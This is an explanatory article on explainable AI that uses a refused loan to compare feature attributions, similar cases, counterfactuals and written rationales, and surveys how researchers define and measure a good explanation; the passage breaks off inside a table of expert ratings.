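# What makes an AI explanation good, and how explainable AI measures it

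## Explanations of AI decisions and the ways they are tested

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system works. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs whose reasoning people could understand, and dates the abbreviation XAI to 2004. Interest rose steeply once neural networks had spread and the European Union's data protection regulation had taken effect in 2018. Researchers have since invented many ways to produce explanations, but they agree much less on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

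A model is a program that has learned from past data how to turn an input into an output. At a bank, the input might be a loan application and the output an estimate of the risk that the applicant will not repay. People can read some models directly. Logistic regression, long used in credit scoring, multiplies each item on the form by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can redo the sum. Nobody can do the same with a neural network or with several hundred decision trees whose outputs are combined. For models like these, researchers use a separate method to produce an explanation afterward, called a post-hoc explanation. The person who receives the explanation is the explainee.

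Readable models would make much of this unnecessary, and in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer them where they are feasible. But no readable version is known for large language models and many other modern systems, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

### Why people ask for explanations

Many automated systems don't explain their decisions, and few people mind, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code. They argue that explanations are needed when the people who set up the problem could not write down everything they care about, which they call incompleteness. For instance, a lender may want a model that treats applicants fairly, but no one can list every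 form of unfair treatment in advance. If the lender can see the reasons for a decision, it can at least look for the forms it failed to list.

The law is another reason to explain AI decisions. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) notes that American lenders have to give specific reasons when they turn someone down. In Europe, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a judgment in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that it must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

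Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who work with explanation methods about their goals in a recent project. Respondents could name several goals: 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, 58.8% enhancing trust, 52.9% debugging, and only 8.8% compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to reply, but the results suggest that most explanations are not made for the refused applicant who appears so often in the literature.

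### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose an applicant named Ruth Adler asks a bank to lend her £12,000 over three years. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £9,000 elsewhere, paid two bills late in the past year and has held the same job for six years. The bank's model estimates her risk of default at 31%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so it refuses her. The model's average estimate for past applicants is 14%.

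A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Here is one for Ruth.

| Input | Ruth's value | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | £9,000 | +8 |
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | +7 |
| Yearly income | £30,000 | +6 |
| Loan requested | £12,000 over 3 years | −1 |
| Time in current job | 6 years | −3 |

The scores are of the kind that SHAP produces, a widely used method that borrows its arithmetic from the theory of cooperative games. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, give the rule that the scores must obey:

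f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is a baseline, and each other term is the contribution of one of the m inputs. With the average estimate as the baseline, Ruth's sum is 14 + 8 + 7 + 6 − 1 − 3 = 31. To calculate the 8 points for debts, the method compares the model's estimate using Ruth's debts with its estimate using other applicants' debts instead. In principle, it repeats this comparison for every combination of the remaining inputs and takes a weighted average.

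The bank could instead show Ruth similar past cases. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built explanations of this sort for an experiment on loan approval: they picked the three applications in the training data that lay closest to the one at hand, showed what the model had predicted for each, and highlighted the values that differed. Ruth might see these three:

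- income £31,000, debts £9,500, two late payments: refused
- income £28,000, debts £8,000, two late payments: refused
- income £33,000, debts £5,000, one late payment: granted

This list doesn't show which difference mattered, so Ruth has to work that out herself. With three cases, she may well get it wrong.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) also uses a loan as an example: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have been offered the loan at £45,000. The aim is to find the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that leads to the outcome the person wants. Ruth's explanation might read: "Had your debts been £4,000 instead of £9,000, you would have received the loan." With debts of £4,000, her estimated risk would have been 19%.

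That is a fall of 12 points, although the attribution gave her debts only 8. Both figures can be right because they rest on different comparisons. The 8 points compare Ruth with applicants in general, while the counterfactual compares her with a version of herself who owes less than most of them. An income of £42,000 might also have changed the decision, and which change counts as smallest depends on how the method weighs a pound of income against a pound of debt. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* acknowledges that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report, since some things are easier to alter than others. For example, Ruth can pay off debts but cannot undo last year's late payments.

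The last of the four is a written rationale, a few sentences in ordinary language: "We declined your application because your debts are high for your income and you made two late payments last year. Your steady employment counted in your favour but did not outweigh these concerns." Language models can now write such texts easily, in two ways. Someone can give the language model the attribution scores to put into words, or give it the application and the decision and ask it to work out the reasons. The two texts might look the same to Ruth. The phrase "high for your income" suggests that the bank's model compared her debts with her income, but the language model could have written it whether or not that happened.

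Moshkovitz and colleagues also list methods that trace an output to particular training examples, methods that look for human-like concepts inside a network, step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, and direct study of a network's internal computations. Research has shifted toward looking inside the network. Of the recent machine-learning papers they examined, 31% covered concept-based methods and 18% covered feature attribution. Practice has shifted less, and 70.6% of the 34 people they surveyed used feature attribution.

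### Three kinds of evaluation

The bank has four candidate explanations and wants to know which to send. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three kinds, which differ in who takes part and how close the task comes to real use. Researchers still use this scheme, for instance in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review purchases from an online merchant's records. The analysts could approve each purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. In one condition they saw only the purchase details, in another they also saw the model's fraud score,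 and in further conditions they also saw feature attributions from one of three methods. Each condition covered 500 transactions.

The score alone cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51, counting the extra time a senior colleague needs for escalated cases. Adding explanations did not significantly reduce the money lost through wrong decisions, and it slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the method. The experiment is about as close to real work as such experiments come, but that realism meant having only three analysts. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with the explanations last, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results for explanations.

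In human-grounded evaluation, researchers still test explanations on people, but with a simpler task. The participants are usually lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find than fraud analysts. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or to say what would have to change for the output to be different. In Ruth's case, a researcher could cover up the word "refused", show a stranger the table of contributions and ask what the bank decided.

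Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave the prediction task to 200 people. Participants saw graphs of a quantity changing over time, with highlighting on the part that had supposedly determined a simulated AI's choice between two classes. They practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. The data were artificial so that nobody could succeed through prior knowledge of the subject. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted well above chance. This is clear evidence about whether people can learn a rule from highlighted graphs, but the experiment was not designed to establish how far the result applies to practical settings, such as a loan officer reviewing an application.

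Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a score without involving people. Many of these scores aim to measure faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the output. In a lending example, Geng and colleagues trained two credit models on data from 39,239 loans, ranked the inputs behind individual predictions by their contributions (using SHAP for the more complex model), and checked whether three commercial language models gave the same rankings. The language models almost always kept the right set of top features when they were given the ranking and asked to return it in a fixed format, but agreement was generally low when they had to find the important features themselves. How much confidence Ruth's written rationale deserves therefore depends partly on whether it was made from attribution scores. However, the test uses the reference ranking as its standard,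 so a flaw in that ranking would also make the score wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed scores most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the kind of model or measure in question, and they wanted the three kinds of evaluation to inform one another. Researchers have mostly used the scores without running such experiments first. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. (The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample.) Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 128 human studies among 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Their much broader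 sample included papers that merely contained keywords related to explainability, which probably explains much of the gap between the two figures.

Some newer work does not fit the scheme well. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses AI models in place of human participants. The model is prompted to imagine being a person whose loan application was rejected and is shown a list of changes that would have led to approval. It then gives two ratings from 1 to 7, one for whether the list is a reasonable explanation of the rejection and one for whether the applicant would make the changes. The study belongs with the computed scores because no people take part, but its ratings are meant to resemble a person's opinion, so their usefulness depends on how closely real applicants would agree with them.

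### No right answer to compare with

Testing the bank's model is more straightforward. The bank takes old loans that were not used to train the model, has the model predict which borrowers defaulted, and counts the mistakes. The bank will never learn whether Ruth would have defaulted, because she did not get the loan, but it has records of whether thousands of other borrowers did.

The files contain no such entry for the right explanation. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) attribute this difficulty partly to users wanting different things: the engineers of a self-driving car may welcome a complicated explanation that its driver has no time to read. There are partial exceptions. Baer and colleagues knew which stretch of each graph mattered because they had constructed the graphs and the simulated AI themselves, and in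 a logistic regression the contributions follow exactly from the weights. But all four of Ruth's explanations could be true and still give her different information, so even a complete and accurate list of contributions doesn't settle whether the list or the sentence about her debts would serve her better.

Practitioners have this problem too. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was one of their difficulties. To check it, they would first need to know what makes an explanation good, and the field has several answers to that.

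## What "explanation goodness" has been taken to mean

One definition comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI*, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. They define an explanation's goodness as a judgment that someone can make by looking at the explanation alone. The judge should not have helped build the system, and reads the explanation as a set of statements, before anyone has used it and without a particular user or task in mind. Hoffman and colleagues thought that the literature broadly agreed on the standards, and gave clarity and precision as examples.

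Explanation goodness is distinct from explanation satisfaction, which is how far users feel that they understand the system after receiving the explanation. A researcher can judge an explanation to be good even if it leaves a user unsatisfied. In *We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates*, Dodge and Burnett (2020) explain that satisfaction is relative to a task, so researchers have to wait until users have finished the task before asking them about it, whereas they can judge goodness at any time, without a task or a user.

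### Why goodness comes first in the chain

Hoffman and colleagues assume that people who start to use an AI system form a mental model of it, meaning their own understanding of what it does and how. They wanted a judgment of this kind because explanations that are good and satisfy users should improve this mental model. A better mental model should then help people perform better with the system and trust it appropriately, so that they rely on it where it is reliable and not elsewhere.

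The claim that good explanations improve users' mental models is a hypothesis about causes, so testing it requires a way to identify good explanations without referring to their effects. If "good" meant "improves the user's mental model", the claim would be true by definition and no experiment could count against it. This is probably the best argument for a definition that leaves out effects.

They argue that researchers should test the link between understanding and performance instead of assuming it. They cite one study in which people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. They also warn that explanations can reinforce a flawed mental model, for example by giving people too much detail.

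### Seven questions for the judge

The judge answers yes or no to each of seven statements on a checklist. We can try the checklist on Ruth Adler's written rationale, which gave her debts and late payments as the reasons for the refusal.

The judge first says whether the explanation helps them understand how the system works. The rationale gives reasons for one decision and reveals little about how the bank's model treats other applicants, so a strict judge might say no. Next, the judge says whether the explanation is satisfying, which is awkward because the measure is meant to be separate from satisfaction. The next two items are whether the explanation is sufficiently detailed and sufficiently complete. The rationale gives no amounts and omits both Ruth's estimated risk of 31% and the bank's limit of 20%. Whether it is sufficient depends on what she wants to do.

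The fifth item is that the explanation is actionable, by which Hoffman and colleagues mean that it helps the reader know how to use the system. This hardly applies to Ruth, because a loan officer uses the bank's model and she does not. She would like to know what to change before she applies again, but the item does not cover that. The last two items are that the explanation shows how accurate or reliable the system is and how trustworthy it is, and the rationale shows neither.

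Hoffman and colleagues give no rule for combining the seven answers into one verdict. More seriously, no item covers whether the explanation is true, since the item on accuracy is about the AI system. If a language model had made up Ruth's rationale, the judge would have nowhere to record that.

The same report illustrates the problem. To test their satisfaction questionnaire, the researchers collected good explanations of everyday technology from experts and wrote bad ones themselves. The good account of hurricane forecasting describes a computer that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates how air moves between them. In the bad account, the computer looks up past hurricanes that began in the same place and picks the path most of them took. The bad account is clear and has a definite sequence of steps, so a judge who knew nothing about forecasting could well tick "understand",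 "satisfying" and "complete" for it.

The agreement on standards that Hoffman and colleagues reported is also hard to find. Hoffman's 2019 slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, list the criteria in the literature as fidelity, completeness, succinctness, "dimensions of variation" and predictability. Only completeness clearly matches an item on the checklist. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a web page that presents the checklist to developers, describes good explanations as plausible, internally consistent, accurate about the thing they explain and useful for the intended user, among other things. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) collects further lists from the literature. One consists of fidelity, understandability and sufficiency, and another of soundness, completeness and not overwhelming the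 user. All of these lists include faithfulness to the system, under various names, but the checklist omits it.

### Whether a judge can leave out the user

Hoffman and colleagues introduce their definition by saying that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction", which seems to undermine the definition. Whether a text explains anything to its readers depends on their needs, their prior knowledge and above all their goals. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the same programme, also cite experiments in which learners' goals determined which explanations were good. It is therefore unclear what a judge could assess without knowing the readers' needs, knowledge and goals.

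The two positions can be partly reconciled. An editor can check a textbook chapter for errors, undefined terms and missing steps before any pupil reads it. Learning still depends on the pupils, so the editor is predicting how well the chapter will teach them, and may be wrong. Similarly, calling a set of statements good could mean predicting that it will work as an explanation for most of the people likely to need one. This would also fit the place of goodness at the start of the causal chain.

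Some of the checklist's questions depend on who the explanation is for. "Sufficiently detailed" means detailed enough for someone to do something, and the item about understanding is worded "helps me understand". A judge with no user in mind will answer for herself, and she is an AI researcher or an expert in the field. She then stands in for the user, though no one has said so. Naming the intended user at the top of the form would fix this, but the judgment could then no longer be called free of context. The questions a judge could answer without a user in mind are whether the explanation's statements are true of the model and whether they contradict one another, and the checklist includes neither.

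Dodge and Burnett defend judging explanations without users on practical grounds. In one of their own experiments, participants had time to see only 14 of an AI system's decisions in a two-hour session. Researchers can examine the template from which a system builds its explanations, run it on a whole set of test cases and look at thousands of results. Dodge and Burnett did this for a system that predicted whether offenders would reoffend and explained each prediction by counting similar people in the training data. In some cases, the system predicted that a person would reoffend, but the explanation showed that most similar people had not. This could happen because the explanation relied on similar cases and the prediction did not. Users would rarely have come across such a case. Some faults are therefore easier to find without users, but a template without such faults is not necessarily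 good for everyone.

The tension between judging goodness in advance and treating it as dependent on context has persisted. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues say that researchers can examine goodness independently of a user, then report that good explanations depend on context. They also criticise systems that give every user the same explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) still lists goodness judged in advance as the first thing to measure. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) hold that the properties of a good explanation depend on user and context, and they leave the final judgment to users. Yet they cite the 2018 report for the view that a good explanation permits a judgment in advance and must therefore be precise and clear. This slightly misreads the report, which says that people can judge explanations in advance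 but does not make this a condition of being good.

### Twelve properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation quality into twelve properties drawn from earlier discussions. An explanation can have each property to a greater or lesser degree, and the paper rejects the view that a system either is or isn't explainable. It calls the properties the Co-12 because every name begins with "co". The examples below are for Ruth.

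| Property | What it describes | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Her debts really did raise the estimate |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | All five inputs appear, not only the two worst |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | An applicant with the same details gets the same table |
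| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | An applicant who earns £100 more gets nearly the same table |
| Contrastivity | How well the explanation sets this outcome apart from others | It shows why the answer was no and not yes |
| Covariate complexity | How hard the features and their interactions are to understand | "Late payments" appears, not an internal code |
| Compactness | The size of the explanation | Five lines, not sixty |
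| Composition | Format and organisation | A table, a chart or a letter |
| Confidence | Whether the explanation includes accurate information about certainty | A margin of error accompanies the 31% |
| Context | Relevance to the user's needs and expertise | It bears on what she wants to do next |
| Coherence | Agreement with what people already know and believe | Late payments count against her, as she would expect |
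| Controllability | How far the user can correct or interact with the explanation | She can ask about a smaller loan |

The first six concern the content of the explanation, the next three its presentation and the last three the user.

The list is most useful for giving correctness and coherence separate rows. Coherence, which much of the field calls plausibility, is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Suppose the bank's model had learned from faulty records that people who have been in a job for a long time are more likely to default. A correct explanation would then show that Ruth's six years with her employer counted against her. She would rightly find this absurd, but the fault would be in the model. Nauta and colleagues point out that someone who checks only whether an explanation seems reasonable cannot tell a bad explanation of a sensible model from a good explanation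 of a bad one. The checklist has the same difficulty with the hurricanes.

Some of the properties conflict. A more complete explanation tends to be longer, and so less compact. Nauta and colleagues say that completeness and compactness need balancing, but not how much of each is right. They advise using several measures that together cover as many properties as possible, and reporting the results side by side. They don't combine the twelve properties into a single score.

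Researchers have rarely done so. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Most of the papers that evaluated their method with numbers covered only one or two of the properties, and those that covered only one often chose coherence. Some recent work covers more. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for models that classify time series, reports on correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. It tests coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree, which Nauta and colleagues list as a possible measure. This differs from coherence as the table defines it, because two methods can agree on an explanation that every user would find baffling.

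### Goodness as part of the definition of explanation

As software engineers, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger want a standard for certifying or auditing systems. Their paper, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), compares four earlier definitions of "explanation". One requires that the information make any member of the target group understand the matter, while another requires only that it contribute to understanding. Leue et al. prefer the weaker definition because explaining usually takes several exchanges.

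In their own first definition, an explanation is information that contributes to someone's understanding of something, given a context and a goal, where that someone represents a target group. For Ruth's letter, the group might be refused applicants, the thing to understand the refusal, the context a letter from the bank, and the goal being able to challenge the decision.

They then list requirements for explainable systems, including goodness. A good explanation must be correct and must measurably help any representative of the target group. "Correct" here means that the explanation can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context. Finally, they add both conditions to the definition of an explanation, which becomes *provably correct* information that *measurably* contributes to understanding.

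Leue and colleagues support this last step with two imagined scenes at a road junction. In one, the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic management system how to get across safely. He needs correct information, but this shows only that he needs a good explanation, which no one would deny. They concede that the added conditions "are not necessary for explanations", but want to include them because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable.

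Under the revised definition, no explanation can be bad. If the bank's letter is false or doesn't help, it isn't an explanation at all, so the bank cannot know whether it has written one until someone has tested the letter on refused applicants. The revised definition also makes the first link in Hoffman and colleagues' chain true by definition. Leue and colleagues could avoid both problems by keeping their first definition for "explanation" and their requirement for "good explanation", without losing anything an auditor needs.

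A strict demand for provable correctness favours statements that are easy to check, which are not always the ones that would help Ruth most. The running example in *In Terms of Explainability* is a coffee machine, which engineers design from specifications. They can deduce from these why it didn't make coffee, although Leue and colleagues admit that a model of its surroundings always idealises. The bank's model, by contrast, learned its rules from past loans. The bank can run it again and prove that debts of £4,000 would have brought Ruth's estimate down to 19%. It is much less clear what would prove that the model's several hundred decision trees treated her debts as "high for her income".

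### Likely and lovely explanations

Leue and colleagues require truth and understanding together. The philosopher Peter Lipton separated them in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), a book about how people choose between rival hypotheses. He observed that the "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which the evidence most supports, or the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is about as likely as an explanation can be, but it explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory can be lovely because it ties many odd events to a single cause, and still be very unlikely.

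Both kinds occur in explanations of AI. "We refused your application because your estimated risk was above our limit" is certainly true of Ruth's case, but she learns almost nothing from it. The story about past hurricanes would give a reader a fair grasp of forecasting if it were true, but computers don't forecast that way. Loveliness also differs from plausibility. A plausible explanation seems true to people, whereas a lovely one would make sense of a great deal if it were true, even though it may seem quite improbable.

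Lipton argued that people use an explanation's loveliness, the understanding it would provide if true, as a guide to how likely it is to be true, and that this is often reasonable in science. The inference is riskier with AI explanations because a made-up rationale can be just as lovely as a faithful one.

### Three complaints behind the word "vague"

The term "good explanation" could be called vague because it has no sharp boundary, because it covers several properties at once, or because it doesn't specify who the explanation is for and why. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others.

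The checklist requires a yes or no answer on whether an explanation is "sufficiently complete" but sets no threshold, so two careful judges may draw the line in different places. If the bank's model used sixty inputs instead of five, someone could list all sixty contributions for Ruth, then remove them one at a time, starting with the smallest. Nearly everyone would call the full list complete and a list of one incomplete, but no single deletion makes the difference. XAITK notes that data on the checklist's reliability would still be valuable, and a large part of reliability is whether judges agree.

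Nauta and colleagues deal with this fault by treating goodness as a matter of degree. The bank doesn't need a threshold if it only wants to know which of two lists is more complete, but a court or an auditor who must pass or fail an explanation does. Leue and colleagues set a threshold with the word "measurably", but it is very low. An explanation that raised applicants' scores on a test of understanding from 40% to 41% would qualify if the experiment was large enough to detect the change.

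Dodge and Burnett have a good test case for the complaint about several properties. In one version of their template, 80 people in the training data matched the offender and 20 of them reoffended, which undercuts the prediction that he will reoffend. They then describe a deliberately poor alternative that includes only the 20 who reoffended, which removes the contradiction by leaving out the other 60 people. Dodge and Burnett think most people would say that goodness had gone down, but they have no way to say by how much, and they call this a critical weakness of judging goodness in advance. Even with sharper boundaries, two judges could agree on every fact about the templates and still disagree about which is better, because one cares more about completeness and the other about consistency between the prediction and its explanation.

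The judges can use Nauta and colleagues' list of properties to locate their disagreement. Lipton's distinction between truth and understanding helps in the same way, on a smaller scale. To choose a template, though, the judges would also need to decide how much each property matters, and it is hard to see how they could do so without knowing what the explanation is for.

The third complaint is that "good" has no complete meaning until someone specifies a user and a purpose. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and the applicant's "character" is too low. If the bank calculates "character" by a fixed formula and the explanation is entirely faithful, a credit analyst who knows the formula learns exactly what happened, while the applicant learns that the bank thinks poorly of him. The explanation's correctness and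 length are the same for both readers, so measuring those properties more finely would not explain why it is good for one and bad for the other.

The checklist shows this fault most plainly, despite the remark about interaction that precedes it. Nauta and colleagues only partly correct it. They make context one of twelve properties, although several of the others also depend on the reader. For example, a feature that is simple to the analyst may mean nothing to the applicant. Context is also among the properties that researchers measure least. Of the 361 papers in the full survey, they list only four that measured it without a user study.

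Leue and colleagues do best on this point. Even without the demand for proof, their first definition requires anyone who applies it to name a target group and a goal. But they also ask that the explanation help any representative of the group, and refused applicants may need to know different things. Ruth may want to know how to get the loan next time, or she may suspect that the bank has recorded someone else's late payments as hers. The sentence about reducing her debts to £4,000 helps only in the first case.

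## How purpose and audience change what counts as a good explanation

Ruth may want to know why the bank's model put her risk at 31%. An auditor checking whether the bank discriminates against women might want to know too, as might a developer at the bank who suspects a fault in the model. If all three received the same four explanations, they would have good reasons to rank them differently.

### One refusal, three readers

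Ruth wants to apply again, so the counterfactual is probably best for her. It gives her a change she can make and a figure to aim for, debts of £4,000 instead of £9,000. The similar cases are next best because one of those applicants got a loan, so Ruth at least sees a combination of income, debts and late payments that was good enough. The letter mentions her debts and late payments but gives no amounts.

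The attribution table contains the most figures but may be the worst of the four for Ruth. It attributes 8 points to her debts, and 31 − 8 is 23, which is above the bank's limit of 20%. If she knows the limit and does this subtraction, she will conclude that paying off debts can't be enough, although the counterfactual shows that it can.

The auditor would put the same table first. The model has no input for sex, so any discrimination would have to come from an input that differs between men and women. Time in current job could be one, because it might count against women who changed jobs after having children. With thousands of these tables, the auditor can compare each input's average contribution for men and for women. The similar cases are less useful, because the model will treat two applicants with the same details alike whatever their sex. The counterfactual covers only debts. The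 letter comes last because its reasons may be invented.

The developer suspects that some of the old loan records are wrong. She would start with the similar cases, since each is a real record that she can look up. In the table she might notice a row that Ruth would skip, which shows that asking for £12,000 lowered Ruth's estimate by a point. That may only mean that most applicants ask for more, or it may be an effect of the wrong records.

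| Explanation | Ruth, applying again | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Similar cases | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Written rationale | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 1 | 2 |

These rankings are judgments about an invented case, and someone could dispute individual positions. A developer who suspected the program code rather than the records would probably rank the attribution first, so a job title alone doesn't determine the ranking.

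### Different questions in the same words

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a reason for such differences. In his view, an explanation answers a why-question, and the words alone don't determine which question someone is asking. The question also depends on the alternatives the person has in mind (the contrast) and on what kind of fact would count as an answer (the standard of relevance). Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) retell his example of the contrast in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not someone else, or why he ate the apple and not something else.

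"Why did the bank refuse Ruth?" works the same way. Ruth wants to know why she got a refusal and not a loan, and only things she can change are relevant to her. The auditor wants to know why the bank refused her when it gave loans to men in similar circumstances. The developer wants to know why the estimate was 31% and not closer to the average of 14%, and the developer would accept an error in the data as a good answer.

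If people may set any standard of relevance they like, almost any informative remark could count as an explanation. Harding and colleagues discuss a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who didn't know that men can't become pregnant might find this less surprising after hearing about the pills, but the pills don't explain it. Harding and colleagues therefore require an answer to a why-question to cite a cause. People's interests can then determine which causes to mention, but not whether something is a cause.

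Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to study how people explain things to each other. He found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, as van Fraassen would expect. They select one or two causes from many and rarely expect a complete list. Explanation is also social, because the explainer adapts it to what she thinks the other person already believes. Miller adds that statistics satisfy people less than causes do, so if Ruth were told "Most applicants like you are refused", she would still ask why.

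Miller concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so his findings apply better to Ruth than to the auditor. An auditor given two selected causes would rightly ask for the others. Miller also warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what lay users will find useful. This is a problem for Hoffman and colleagues' checklist, which relies on such experts as judges.

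### Choosing an explanation to suit an end

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule for choosing explanation methods according to their purpose. Someone who wants an explanation should first specify the topic (what to explain), the stakeholder (to whom) and the goal (why). Together these define an end, and people ought to adopt a method if and only if it furthers that end. Buchholz separates topic from stakeholder because one person can ask about several things. A loan applicant interested in machine learning may want to know both why the bank refused her and how the model works internally, and she needs a different explanation for each.

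The same person's goals can also change. If Ruth suspects that the late payments on her record aren't hers, the counterfactual no longer helps. The attribution table, which was her worst option, becomes her best, since it shows her the mistake and the 7 points she lost because of it.

Buchholz takes the opposite view. He considers counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision but not for getting a better one next time, because they ignore how one change in the world causes others. This is a real weakness. For instance, an income of £42,000 might have got Ruth the loan, but if she has to change employers to earn it, she loses the six years in her job that lowered her estimate. The counterfactual about debts is safer if she can pay them off from savings. A counterfactual's usefulness therefore depends on which change it describes, so a rule that classes whole methods as suitable or unsuitable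 is too coarse. The bank also has to choose between imperfect explanations, so it needs to know how much each one helps.

Harding and colleagues offer a way to calculate this. They imagine a listener who is uncertain about what caused an event and has a decision to make. The listener can take various actions, and each brings a reward that depends on how things really are. A speaker who knows the facts chooses an explanation to help, and the listener updates his beliefs in light of what she chose to mention. In simplified notation, the goodness of an explanation m is:

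Goodness(m) = Σ P(a | m) · R(a) − Σ P(a) · R(a)

Both sums run over the possible actions a. R(a) is the reward that an action actually brings, P(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes it after hearing the explanation, and P(a) is the probability that he takes it without one. The result is the improvement in the listener's expected reward.

In their own example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob also has a thatched roof and wonders whether to replace it. He doesn't know whether thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, either one can, or it takes both. If both played a part, "because of the roof" and "because of the drought" are equally true. But Bob needs to know whether thatch matters. The answer about the roof rules out the possibility that only drought does, while the answer about the drought leaves him unsure.

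The formula also applies to Ruth. Suppose she can either use her savings to pay off £5,000 of debt or keep them and wait for the late payments to drop off her record. Only paying off the debt would get her the loan, but at first she thinks both options are equally likely to work. If a loan is worth 1 to her and no loan 0, her expected reward without an explanation is 0.5. The counterfactual leads her to pay off the debt, which raises her expected reward to 1, so the counterfactual's goodness is 0.5. The letter mentions both debts and late payments, so it leaves her undecided and scores 0. If the table convinced her that no single change would be enough, she might give up, and the table's goodness would be −0.5. For an auditor deciding whether to investigate the bank, the counterfactual about Ruth's debts would probably score 0.

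The bank often won't know what the recipient has to decide. Harding and colleagues then substitute a general task in which the listener chooses one variable to change, trying to reverse the outcome in as many likely situations as possible. This is a sensible default, though it is more useful to people who want to change the outcome than to people who want to know whether it was lawful. They also assume that the speaker only wants to help, but a bank explaining a refusal may be at least as keen to avoid a complaint.

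### How people rate the criteria for different uses

The best direct evidence on whether priorities change with use comes from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. They gave each of 35 explainability experts one of five imagined applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis. The experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important 12 criteria would be for up to six uses. Here are some of their average ratings.

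| Criterion | Improving the model | Auditing the model | Assessing what the AI can do | Making a decision with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.54 | 4.09 | 4.14 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 4.37 | 3.23 | 3.11 |
| Stability across similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 3.49 | 4.20 | 3.97 |
| Helping to choose the next action | 3.48 | 3.06 | 3.69 | 3.91 |

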